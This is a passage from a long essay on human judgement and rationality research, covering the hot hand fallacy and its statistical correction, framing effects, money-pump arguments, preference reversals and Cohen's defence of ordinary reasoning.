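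Game records are hard to interpret because opponents may guard a player more closely after a few hits, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 26 members of Cornell's men's and women's teams. Most took 100 shots each, from a distance where they could be expected to make about half. On average they made 49 per cent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 per cent after three or more misses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

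Gilovich and his colleagues concluded that players and fans were under a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They attributed it to what Tversky and Kahneman had called belief in the law of small numbers, the expectation that a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Random sequences contain more long runs than people expect, so people take a run as a sign that something has changed. Players were unconvinced. Nautilus quotes Stephen Curry, who once made 105 three-point shots in a row after a practice, as saying that the researchers "don't know what they're talking about at all". Some behavioural economists took such disbelief as evidence of the illusion's strength.

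### Three flips of a coin

The 1985 test assumed that a player with a constant 50 per cent chance of success would, on average, make half of the shots that follow a streak of hits. The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo proved this false in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018). In their simplest example, someone flips a fair coin three times, records the result of each flip that immediately follows a head, and calculates the share of heads among the recorded results.

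| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---:|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two of the eight sequences have no share to record. The other six are equally likely, and their average share is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

Each flip is still independent of the ones before it. The six sequences contain eight flips that come right after a head, and four of those land heads. The average falls below half because every sequence counts equally, however many of these flips it contains. HHH contributes two heads but has the same weight as THT, which contributes one tail.

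A researcher who works out each player's success rate after a hit and then averages over players is doing the same thing. If p is the chance of success and n the number of shots, the expected rate after a hit is

p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹) − (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1).

*Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic of streak* (2024) derives this formula independently. For a fair coin, the expected share of heads after a head is 5/12 in three flips and 49.5 per cent in 100 flips, where the bias is too small to matter. But the bias grows with the length of the streak, because longer streaks are rarer and they overlap. A fourth head in a row completes another streak of three, so the next flip counts too, whereas a tail ends the streak. After streaks of five in 100 flips, the expected share of heads is only 35 per cent.

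### What the correction does to the shooting data

The bias lowers the expected success rate after hits and raises it after misses. A player who takes 100 shots with a constant 50 per cent chance should therefore appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players shot about 4 points better after three hits, a difference 12 points above that expected by chance.

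Miller and Sanjurjo also corrected each player's result separately, using the player's overall success rate and number of shots. The average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. The starting figure is 3 because it excludes one player who took no shots after three hits. The number of players who did better after hits rose from 15 to 19 out of 25. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season had a success rate 12 percentage points above the median three-point shooter's.

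They checked this by rearranging each player's hits and misses into every possible order. The rearranged sequences show what differences to expect from a player whose chance of success never changes. Because these sequences contain the same bias as the real one, the test needs no correction. It gave a similar result.

Much of the statistical evidence comes from one man, listed in the dataset as Shooter 109. He missed his first nine shots, soon after made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, then made 16 in a row. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) ran eight tests on the whole group, using two measures and streaks of one to four shots. Four tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, but only one remained so without Shooter 109. That test compares shooting after three hits with shooting after three misses, so the survey article *Randomization Inference*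 (2024) goes too far in concluding that nothing is left without him. Leaving him out of Miller and Sanjurjo's figures lowers the average difference only from about 13 points to 11, which is still large, but the estimate becomes much less certain.

Ritzwoller and Romano also showed that the experiment was too small. Suppose half of all players' shooting percentages rise by 3.8 points after three hits and fall by 3.8 after three misses. They consider this a generous guess at a realistic hot hand. By their formula, an experiment would need about 17,000 shots to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The Cornell players took about 2,500. So even with the right calculation, failing to find the hot hand would have been weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

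Miller and Sanjurjo applied the same correction to the other shooting experiments they could find:

| Players | Shots per player | Corrected difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Olympic players | 40 | +18 |
| Cornell players | mostly 100 | +13 |
| NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | +8 |
| Former college players | 540 | +7 |
| Spanish semi-professionals | mostly 900 or more | +4 |

All five differences are positive, but they shrink as the number of shots per player grows, which is a reason to distrust the largest ones. Before the correction, the Olympic players shot 2 points worse after hits, so their positive result depends entirely on the correction. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that all these estimates are too low if anything, because three hits in a row are an unreliable sign that a player is "hot". Some of these streaks will be luck, which dilutes the effect.

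### Whether people still overestimate streaks

The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the correction to the hot-hand research but argued in *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015) that two of the three original findings still hold: fans believe the effect is much larger than it is, and they see streaks even in random sequences.

The fans expected a player who makes 70 per cent of free throws to make 74 per cent after a hit and 66 per cent after a miss, a difference of 8 points. As a rough comparison, *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) reports that a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes of a whole NBA season found that making one free throw raised the chance of making the next by only 2 to 3 points. For ordinary shots, the fans expected a difference of 19 points after a single hit or miss, more than the corrected Cornell figure for three in a row.

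Ritzwoller and Romano urge caution about the survey because the fans were judging an imaginary player and the questions may have suggested that one shot affects the next. They found no study that measured people's expectations in a form directly comparable with the shooting data.

Miller and Sanjurjo cite evidence that people can detect a hot hand. In the Cornell experiment, players and observers bet on each shot, and the original researchers concluded that the bettors couldn't predict the results. Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets and found that players shot about 7 percentage points better when the bettor had predicted a hit. In another study, semi-professionals ranked their teammates by how much they improve after three hits, without watching the experiment. The rankings correlated at 0.60 with the actual improvements. This shows that players know which teammates are streaky, but they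 could rank them perfectly and still exaggerate the effect for each of them. Fans probably do exaggerate the hot hand, but this is a much weaker claim than the one that made the 1985 study famous.

### The gambler's fallacy

Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks tails is "due" after several heads in a row, whereas someone who believes in the hot hand expects a streak to continue. Psychologists have attributed both errors to representativeness. A run of heads doesn't seem typical of a fair coin, so people expect tails to restore the balance. In basketball, they have no reason to assume that a player's chance of scoring is constant, so they conclude from a run of hits that the player is hot.

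In 2009 Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren defended a closely related intuition, that a mixed pattern such as HHT is more likely than HHH. For example, among the eight possible sequences of three flips, HH appears at least once in three (HHH, HHT and THH), while HT appears in four (HHT, HTH, HTT and THT). Each pair occurs four times in total, but HHH contains two of the HHs. A person who notices only whether a pattern has turned up will therefore see HT more often than HH.

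In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) describes a bet on 20 coin flips. You win $100 if HHHH appears and lose $100 if HHHT appears, so you break even if both appear. HHHH has just under a 50 per cent chance of appearing at least once, compared with about 75 per cent for HHHT, so you would lose about $27 per game on average.

HHT also takes an average of 8 flips to appear, and HHH takes 14. A person waiting for HHT who has seen two heads and gets a third still needs only a tail. A person waiting for HHH who gets a tail has to start again. Irregular patterns have a similar advantage over regular ones, since HTHTHT takes an average of 84 flips and HTTHTH takes 66. (Gigerenzer gives the second figure as 64, which overlooks that the final H can be the start of another attempt.)

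None of this makes tails more likely after a run of heads. If two people watch the same coin, one waiting for HHT and the other for HHH, each has an even chance of seeing their pattern first, because the flip after the first HH decides who wins. The average waits differ only because how much longer the loser must wait depends on which pattern they need. Gigerenzer agrees that it is a fallacy to expect tails on the next flip. He defends the intuition about patterns only when the pattern is shorter than the whole sequence a person sees.

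Some of the original questions don't ask about patterns within a longer sequence. In a 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky told people that in 72 of a city's families with six children, the order of births was girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl. They then asked how many families had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, but the median answer was 30. Each family has exactly six children, so neither pattern has more chances to appear. The median answer was therefore wrong, though people may have been applying an intuition that works for longer sequences.

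Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that their result may help explain why the gambler's fallacy persists. Someone who sees many short sequences and gives each one equal weight will find that heads follows heads less than half the time, as in the table of three flips. Experience would then seem to confirm that tails is due. To avoid this mistake, people would have to give more weight to sequences that contain more evidence, which the researchers in 1985 also failed to do.

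### Random error that looks like bias

Another mistake is to expect people's average estimates to match the facts even when individual estimates are very noisy. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and their colleagues published a study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. The students overestimated rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as heart disease. The researchers attributed much of this to availability, since people hear a lot about some rare dangers and easily recall them.

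Gigerenzer attributes the pattern to regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, items that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Francis Galton noticed this with height in the nineteenth century. On average, the sons of short fathers were taller than their fathers, and the fathers of short sons were taller than their sons. Each result seems to show a trend between the generations, but the trends run in opposite directions.

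Suppose that a typical cause of death kills 1,000 people a year, that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten for both the true numbers and people's estimates, and that the two correlate at 0.73 on this scale. Gigerenzer cites a review that found this average correlation for judgements of frequency. A cause that kills 10 people is two standard deviations below the typical one. The average estimate for such causes will be 2 × 0.73, or 1.46, standard deviations below, which is about 35 deaths, so people seem to overestimate rare causes. But if one starts from the causes that people think kill 10 a year, the true average is also about 35, and people seem to underestimate them.

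Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal when they repeated the study in 2005. Plotting the estimates against the true numbers gave almost the same curve as in 1978. When they plotted the true numbers against the estimates, the apparent bias switched direction. Causes that people estimated at 10 to 100 deaths a year actually killed about 50 to 500 people.

This weakens the explanation from availability, because the same curve can arise without it. But estimates for the rarest causes in both studies were still biased by Gigerenzer's own definition, which is a systematic gap between a true value and the average judgement of a person or group. Purely random errors would not produce this gap. If each student's estimate were equally likely to be the true number multiplied or divided by a random factor, the errors would cancel out in the kind of average the researchers used. Averages that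 are too high for rare causes and too low for common ones mean that people also pull their estimates towards the middle, as the German students did with letters. That is sensible for someone who knows little about the individual causes, but the resulting errors are predictable.

Regression also can't explain why people rank some causes of death in the wrong order. The students in 1978 gave a higher average estimate for tornadoes than for asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people. Pulling both estimates towards the middle would narrow the gap but leave asthma ahead. Availability remains a plausible explanation, since tornadoes make the news and asthma deaths rarely do.

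### The bias bias

Gigerenzer calls the mistake in all these cases the "bias bias", researchers' tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error or no demonstrable error at all. He gives three sources for it. Researchers overlook how small samples behave, as in work on streaks and coin flips. They mistake random error for systematic error, as in work on judgments about causes of death and, in his view, some of the evidence for overconfidence. They also assume that two logically equivalent descriptions give a listener the same information, which is the assumption at issue in the dispute about framing.

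He also suggests that behavioural economists have a motive to keep finding departures from rational choice theory, because they defined their field by them. Companies can benefit too. After a jury in Alaska awarded $5.3 billion in 1994 to people harmed by the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon quietly funded mock-jury research that cast doubt on jurors' abilities, and used the results in its appeal. These motives are a good reason to check such research carefully, but they don't show that the errors it reports aren't real.

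Grouping the cases together makes the researchers' statistics look worse than they were. The basketball study is the only one that compared people's beliefs with a miscalculated standard. Kahneman and Tversky were right about the families with six children, and the dispute over the 1978 study is about what caused people's errors, not about the death statistics. Even the basketball case is less settled than Gigerenzer suggests. He writes that coaches and players have good reason to believe in the hot hand, but he doesn't discuss how much of the evidence depends on one player or whether people exaggerate the effect.

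He also overstates some of the evidence on his side. He writes that he and his colleagues found no replication of the letter experiment and then repeated it "with all consonants". But they tested only eight consonants and had found Peter White's replication.

A more basic problem is that a handful of mistakes can't establish a bias among researchers. Gigerenzer mentions that Wikipedia lists about 175 biases, and he discusses a few for which he thinks the researchers went wrong. Lopes objected to questions chosen because people fail them, and Gigerenzer's choice of examples is open to the same objection. To find out whether researchers are biased, one would have to sample published findings at random and count both the cases where researchers wrongly reported an error and the cases where they excused a real one.

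## Whether inconsistency is a fault

Even when researchers choose a suitable rule and apply it correctly, they still have to show that breaking it is a fault. Whether it is depends partly on which of two standards they use. One is coherence, which is whether a person's judgements fit together under the rules of logic, probability or choice. The other is correspondence, which is whether judgements match the facts or succeed in the world. The question about the letter R tests correspondence, because researchers can check the answer by counting words. The Linda problem tests coherence, because Linda doesn't exist and researchers can only check whether people's judgements about her fit together.

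Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, illustrate the difference between coherence and accuracy with beliefs about AIDS. A person who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does, is coherent. A person who is 99.9 per cent sure that HIV causes AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't, is incoherent but much closer to the truth. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a view similar to the first and failed to start a timely treatment programme, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result.

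An incoherence is a defect even when it is small and harmless, though coherence alone is clearly not enough for good judgement. The second person's figures add up to 100.9 per cent, so at least one needs to change, and the person can see this without learning anything more about HIV.

Researchers can often judge choices only by whether they are coherent. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) compared choosing between two options with viewing two mountains. If one peak looks higher from the valley and the other looks higher from the ridge, a surveyor can find out which impression is wrong, but nobody can check a preference this way. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that decision theory had made coherence its only criterion to avoid "the difficult problem of justifying values". A researcher can point out that someone's choices conflict without telling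 that person what to want. But this also makes it harder to call the conflict a fault, because two conflicting preferences, unlike two conflicting beliefs, need not include a mistake about the world.

### One disease, two descriptions

Their best-known example asks people to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Two groups of students chose between a safe programme and a risky one:

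| Group | Safe programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| 152 students | "200 people will be saved" (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| 155 students | "400 people will die" (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups faced the same two programmes. Description invariance is the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. No student saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 per cent) would have picked the safe programme if shown the first version and the risky one if shown the second.

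Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, according to the theory, and each extra unit matters less than the one before. Suppose the value of a gain grows with its square root. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the safe programme looks better. If losses work the same way, 400 deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

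The 1981 article draws cautious conclusions. It notes that someone who discovers the conflict may have no obvious way to decide which choice to give up, and allows that such reversals are not "necessarily irrational", since looking for other ways to describe a problem takes effort. Later statements were firmer. In 1990 Tversky and two colleagues called description invariance "normatively unassailable".

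### What a speaker's wording reveals

In *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie deny that logically equivalent descriptions have to get the same response. They argue that a listener learns from a speaker's choice of words as well as from their literal meaning. Two descriptions are "information equivalent" only if the choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. For example, people may tend to call a cup "half full" when somebody has been filling it and "half empty" when somebody has been drinking from it.

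To test whether speakers choose their words in this way, they had people roll a die six times and describe the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had weighted some of the dice so that unexpected results would be common. When black and white each came up three times, 83 per cent of people whose die had one black side reported how often it came up black. Only 36 per cent did so when the die had five black sides. People therefore tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

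A listener can use the speaker's wording as evidence about which die the speaker rolled. Suppose you think the two dice equally likely. If you hear "black three times out of six", the probability that the die had only one black side is 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or 70 per cent. If you hear "white three times out of six", it is 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.64), or 21 per cent. The reports are logically equivalent, but they should lead you to different conclusions about the die.

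Listeners do seem to pick up such clues. In another experiment, people had a full cup and an empty one. After pouring half the water from one to the other, they were asked to put a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup on a marked square. They chose the cup that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty one. In 2003 McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson had found similar results with written questions about cups and medical treatments. Speakers were more likely to give a treatment's death rate when it was higher than usual, and listeners could work out from the wording what was usual.

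This helps to explain why people like a treatment better when they read that 80 per cent of patients survive than when they read that 20 per cent die. Mentioning deaths suggests that the treatment is worse than the alternatives. Wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks more generally. In another experiment, people described a research team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to give its success rate if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read that it was incompetent, even though the success rate was the same in both cases.

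A listener who responds to these clues is being sensible, but the experiments on wording don't show that this is why people prefer a treatment described by its survival rate. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the older explanation, in which a word such as "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat". Both explanations predict that people will prefer beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". Sher and McKenzie also claim only that the leaked information justifies the direction of the effect, so a listener could be right to adjust a little but still adjust far too much.

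Sher and McKenzie were more tentative about the disease problem, writing that "we do not know" whether leaked information matters much in problems of this kind. In one study, people read complete descriptions of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then described them to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the safe programme, 81 per cent described its outcome as lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the safe option therefore reveals something about the speaker's preference. But most people described the gamble by mentioning both lives saved and deaths, whereas each version of the original problem mentions only one.

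The effect may also arise because "200 people will be saved" leaves readers wondering about the other 400. DeKay (2024) reports that researchers can amplify, eliminate or even reverse the effect by describing one option completely and the other incompletely. Yet some effect remains when both descriptions are complete, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

Leaked information is even less likely to explain the results of a two-stage game in the 1981 article. Players had a 75 per cent chance of leaving with nothing after the first stage. Before it began, they chose what they would get if they reached the second stage, either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45. Of 85 people, 74 per cent chose the $30. Another 81 people chose directly between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. The overall odds were the same as in the two-stage game, since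 0.25 × 0.80 is 0.20, but only 42 per cent chose the $30 option. One participant in ten played for real money, with a ball drawn from a bag in front of everyone. It is hard to see what participants could have learned about the bag from the experimenter's wording beyond the stated odds.

### People with no settled preference

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) offers a second defence, which does not depend on leaked information. Description invariance assumes that a rational person can rank any two options, or is exactly indifferent between them. The paper's example is a hat that someone values at between $10 and $20, with no precise figure in mind. This person can reasonably have no preference between the hat and $12, or between the hat and $13, while still preferring $13 to $12.

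The disease problem could be similar. Someone torn between saving some people for certain and trying to save everyone may have no settled preference, in which case neither choice is wrong. Someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved can't choose wrongly either, because both programmes save 200 on average.

This is a good defence of each choice on its own. It doesn't explain why the wording pushes most people in the same direction, and it makes the wording more important in practice, because whoever words the question can greatly influence the answer. People without settled preferences also need to keep track of their earlier choices. Otherwise, the owner of $13 could swap it for the hat and later sell the hat for $12, losing a dollar without ever acting against a preference. McKenzie and colleagues accept that, on their account, earlier choices have to influence later ones.

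### The money pump

The most famous argument for coherent preferences also involves a series of trades that leaves someone worse off. It concerns transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Suppose that Ann instead prefers C to A, so her preferences run in a circle. She owns A, and a trader makes three offers:

1. The trader offers C in exchange for A and $1. Ann prefers C, so she accepts.
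2. The trader offers B in exchange for C and $1. Ann prefers B, so she accepts.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for B and $1. Ann prefers A, so she accepts.

Ann has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

This assumes that each preference is worth at least a dollar to her, that her preferences stay the same while she trades, and that the trader knows what they are. It also assumes that she considers each offer in isolation, which is the easiest assumption to reject. Suppose Ann knows that all three offers are coming and that the trading stops as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she swaps C for B, she will then swap B for A. Since she prefers C to A, she pays $1 for C and refuses the next offer, so nobody has exploited her.

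*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore sets a harder test. The person has to lose money keeping something they could have kept for free, even though they knew from the start which choices were coming. A different series of offers passes this test. First, Ann can pay $1 to keep A and end the trading. If she declines, the trader offers her B in exchange for A. If she declines again, the trader offers her C for A.

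Ann reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers C to A. At the second offer, then, she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between paying $1 to keep A and ending up with B. She prefers A, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. Looking ahead doesn't prevent this loss unless she can also commit to refusing all three offers.

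The money-pump argument proves that a trader could, in some possible situation, take money from a person with circular preferences. It does not show that people with such preferences lose money in ordinary life, where they may never meet such a trader. Anyone who says that incoherence is costly in practice needs evidence of actual losses.

### The search for actual losses

Arkes and colleagues looked for cases of people being repeatedly exploited through their circular preferences. They found 107 articles that mentioned transitivity together with money pumps or Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss), but none documented such a case.

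Gigerenzer later described these as over 100 studies that reported violations of transitivity, but the 2016 review makes a weaker claim. It selected articles by search terms, and the reviewers read an article in full only if its title or abstract suggested that it had tested whether people could be exploited. Much writing on money pumps is theoretical, so there may have been very few real tests. If so, it is not surprising that nobody has succeeded in pumping money out of people.

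More direct evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated these in 1971 with pairs of bets such as the following:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people preferred to play the first but asked a higher price for the second. Suppose someone prices the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell them the second for $5, swap it for the first, which they would rather have, and buy that back for $3. They end up with no bet and $2 less than they started with.

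The reviewers found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related failures, but only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In one, a third of choices were reversals at first, but that rate halved after three rounds in which a trader exploited them and was below 5 per cent after nine. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds. In a third, reversals fell from 55 to 1. In the fourth, reversals were already rare and didn't become rarer, but their average cost fell by 39 per cent.

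Arkes and colleagues emphasise that people learned quickly. The same studies show that inconsistent people can lose money, as critics of incoherence predicted. People learned because a trader took their money immediately and repeatedly. Without a trader, the results are mixed. Several studies found that reversals became less common with repetition, but one that used real money found no decline over six rounds. Someone choosing a pension or a house gets much less practice and may never discover what the alternative would have been worth.

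The reviewers also searched for evidence that framing effects and other inconsistencies do harm, and found almost nothing. They then asked about 1,000 decision researchers for examples. Of the ten studies suggested, they thought only one was worth a closer look, an experiment on bets that break the conjunction rule. The reviewers acknowledged that failing to find harm doesn't prove there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have found none and been unable to publish.

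The conclusion has nevertheless spread. *As-If Behavioral Economics* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2010) had already complained that behavioural economists had almost no evidence linking departures from the standard rules to lower earnings, worse health or shorter lives. *Rethinking Rationality* (Pothos and Pleskac, 2022) cites the review for the claim that such evidence is lacking. This is a fair complaint about researchers who assume that these departures do a lot of harm, but it gives no reason to think that they do little.

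### Giving up money for nothing

One experiment in the 1981 article shows people choosing an outcome that is worse whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices, having looked at both first:

- A: a sure gain of $240, or B: a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- C: a sure loss of $750, or D: a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

Most chose A in the first pair and D in the second, and 73 per cent chose both. Only 3 per cent chose B and C, although A and D are the worse combination. Together, A and D give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. B and C give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the researchers presented the combined bets to another 86 students, all chose the better one.

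These choices are much harder to defend than those in the disease problem. Everyone who wants money should prefer B and C, and no guess about the experimenter's opinions could make A and D worth more. The students made this mistake because they considered each pair separately.

Real money didn't remove the error. Another 126 people faced the same choices with the amounts divided by 50, and 60 per cent chose the inferior combination. One in ten of the 126 played the bets they had chosen. The inferior combination cost those who played it only 20 cents, so the experiment shows that people will give money away for nothing, but not that they would give away much. Arkes and colleagues quote from this article but do not discuss the experiment.

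### When inconsistency makes sense

Some choices look inconsistent only because the researcher has left out something the person cares about. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding a second apple shouldn't matter to someone who simply prefers an apple to nothing, so the guest breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. But the guest follows the same policy in both cases, which is never to take the last piece of fruit.

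A defender of coherence can reply that "an apple" and "the last apple" are different options, which removes the inconsistency. This is a good reply, but if researchers can always describe the options more finely, they can explain away any inconsistency. Sen himself concludes that to test whether someone is consistent, researchers first need to know which differences matter to that person, and that they can't learn this from the choices alone.

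Consistency can also take more effort than it is worth. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs to compare. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years they state. The more serious difficulty is that checking pairs isn't enough. For example, "Anna or Ben took the money", "Anna didn't take it" and "Ben didn't take it" are consistent in pairs but can't all be true. The number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of pairs, so nobody could check them all. This excuses some inconsistency across everything a person believes, but it is a poor excuse for inconsistency between two statements on the same page.

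Some researchers go further and argue that incoherence can help. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, argue that a decision process that sometimes produces circular choices can earn more when the brain handles information imperfectly. Nathan Berg and two colleagues gave more than 800 people 72 problems and found that those who broke the rules of expected utility and of consistency over time earned more on average, even after allowing for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. But earnings in an experiment depend on which problems the researchers set, so inconsistent people may not do better elsewhere.

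In another study, Berg, Guido Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. They found no correlation between the accuracy of people's estimates and how consistent those estimates were with one another under Bayes's rule. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The true figures obey Bayes's rule, so anyone whose estimates break it must have at least one of them wrong, but a consistent set of estimates may still be entirely wrong.

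### One bet or a hundred

In 1981, ten years before she wrote about the rhetoric of irrationality, Lola Lopes questioned expected utility theory as a standard of rational choice. Under this theory, a rational person weights the value of each outcome to them by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. You might refuse to bet once on a fair coin toss that would win you $2,000 or lose you $1,000, but agree to make the same bet 100 times. Lopes argued that this is reasonable because choosing in the short run differs from choosing in the long run.

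The longer game is attractive because it has a higher average payoff and a much smaller chance of loss. A single bet is worth $500 on average, but you have a one in two chance of losing. A hundred bets are worth $50,000 on average. If you win w of them, your total is 2,000w − 1,000(100 − w), or 3,000w − 100,000 dollars. You lose overall only if you win 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300.

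Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel published a rebuttal in 1983 that defended expected utility theory. The economist Paul Samuelson had published a strong argument for the theory twenty years earlier. Suppose you would refuse the bet however much you had already won or lost. After 99 bets, you would rather stop than play the hundredth, so you should prefer a game of 99 bets to a game of 100. By the same reasoning, you should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none, so you can't consistently agree to 100.

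Samuelson's argument depends on the word "always". Suppose that every dollar below your present wealth matters 2.5 times as much to you as a dollar above it. A single bet is then worth half of 2,000 minus half of 2,500, or −250, so you refuse. With two bets, you have a one-in-four chance of winning $4,000, a one-in-two chance of winning $1,000 and a one-in-four chance of losing $2,000. That is worth 1,000 + 500 − 1,250, or +250, so you accept. This is an ordinary calculation of expected utility. Samuelson's argument doesn't apply here because you would accept another bet whether you won or lost the first.

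The pattern Lopes described can therefore be consistent with the theory, and people who show it may not be making a mistake. She was right that a good long-run average gives someone who can bet only once no reason to accept the bet. But defenders of the theory don't need to appeal to the long run, since they derive its formula from rules of consistent choice.

Journals normally let the original author reply to a rebuttal, but no reply from Lopes appeared. Gigerenzer recalls her telling him that she had submitted one and that it was "oddly not published". The published exchange therefore ended with her critics, though this has no bearing on who was right.

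Her example also resembles the experiment in which students chose between two pairs of bets without combining them. Someone who is offered the coin bet on 100 separate occasions, and refuses each time because one loss would hurt, gives up an average gain of $50,000 and avoids a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. Refusing is sensible if there is only one bet, but many risks in ordinary life are small and recur.

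## What gives a norm its authority

The subjects in these experiments didn't choose the rules that decide whether their answers are right, and many had never heard of them. Anyone who calls the subjects irrational has to explain why they should have followed those rules anyway. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that rules of reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's own judgements about what follows from what. If he was right, experiments can show that people make mistakes but not that they are irrational.

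Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, began with a puzzle. Psychologists were reporting serious and systematic errors among students, yet enough of those students went on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. Stephen Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out Cohen's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Only people's intuitions about particular inferences can justify a theory of how people ought to reason. The right theory is the simplest set of principles that fits most of those intuitions.
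2. A psychological theory of people's reasoning competence is also the simplest set of principles that fits most of the same intuitions.
3. The two theories therefore contain the same principles.
4. So ordinary people have the right principles, and their mistakes come from failing to apply them.

An intuition here is an untutored inclination to judge that an inference is right or wrong. The principles of reasoning needn't fit every intuition, just as the ideal gas laws needn't fit real gases exactly. Cohen's argument allows that people may often reason badly, but not that they have the wrong principles. If psychologists found that people's principles differed from those in the theory of how people ought to reason, he wrote, that would be a reason to revise the theory.

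### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers call Cohen's method of justification reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it, and John Rawls made it famous in ethics. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one or the other until the two are consistent.

Suppose you judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. You also believe that a town can't have more red-haired dentists than dentists, and that rain with wind tomorrow is no more likely than rain. The conjunction rule fits those two beliefs but conflicts with your judgement about Linda. You could reject the rule, but you would then have to explain why Linda's case is different. Most people would rather change their minds about her. The rule then has authority over you because it follows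 from what you already believe about dentists and the weather.

### Competence and performance

Cohen's distinction between knowing a principle (competence) and applying it (performance) comes from linguistics. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, give the example "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." Almost everyone rejects this sentence, but English grammar probably allows it. It means that the thing he wanted cost a sum of money, and what that sum would buy in Germany was amazing. Readers have the competence to understand the sentence because they know the rules, but their performance fails because they can't keep track of all its parts.

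The selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, shows how this might work in reasoning. Four cards show A, G, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with an A has a 3 on the back. The standard answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 3 can break the rule. Many people choose A and 3, or only A. In one group, five of 128 university students answered a problem of this kind correctly. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people chose the right envelopes to check.

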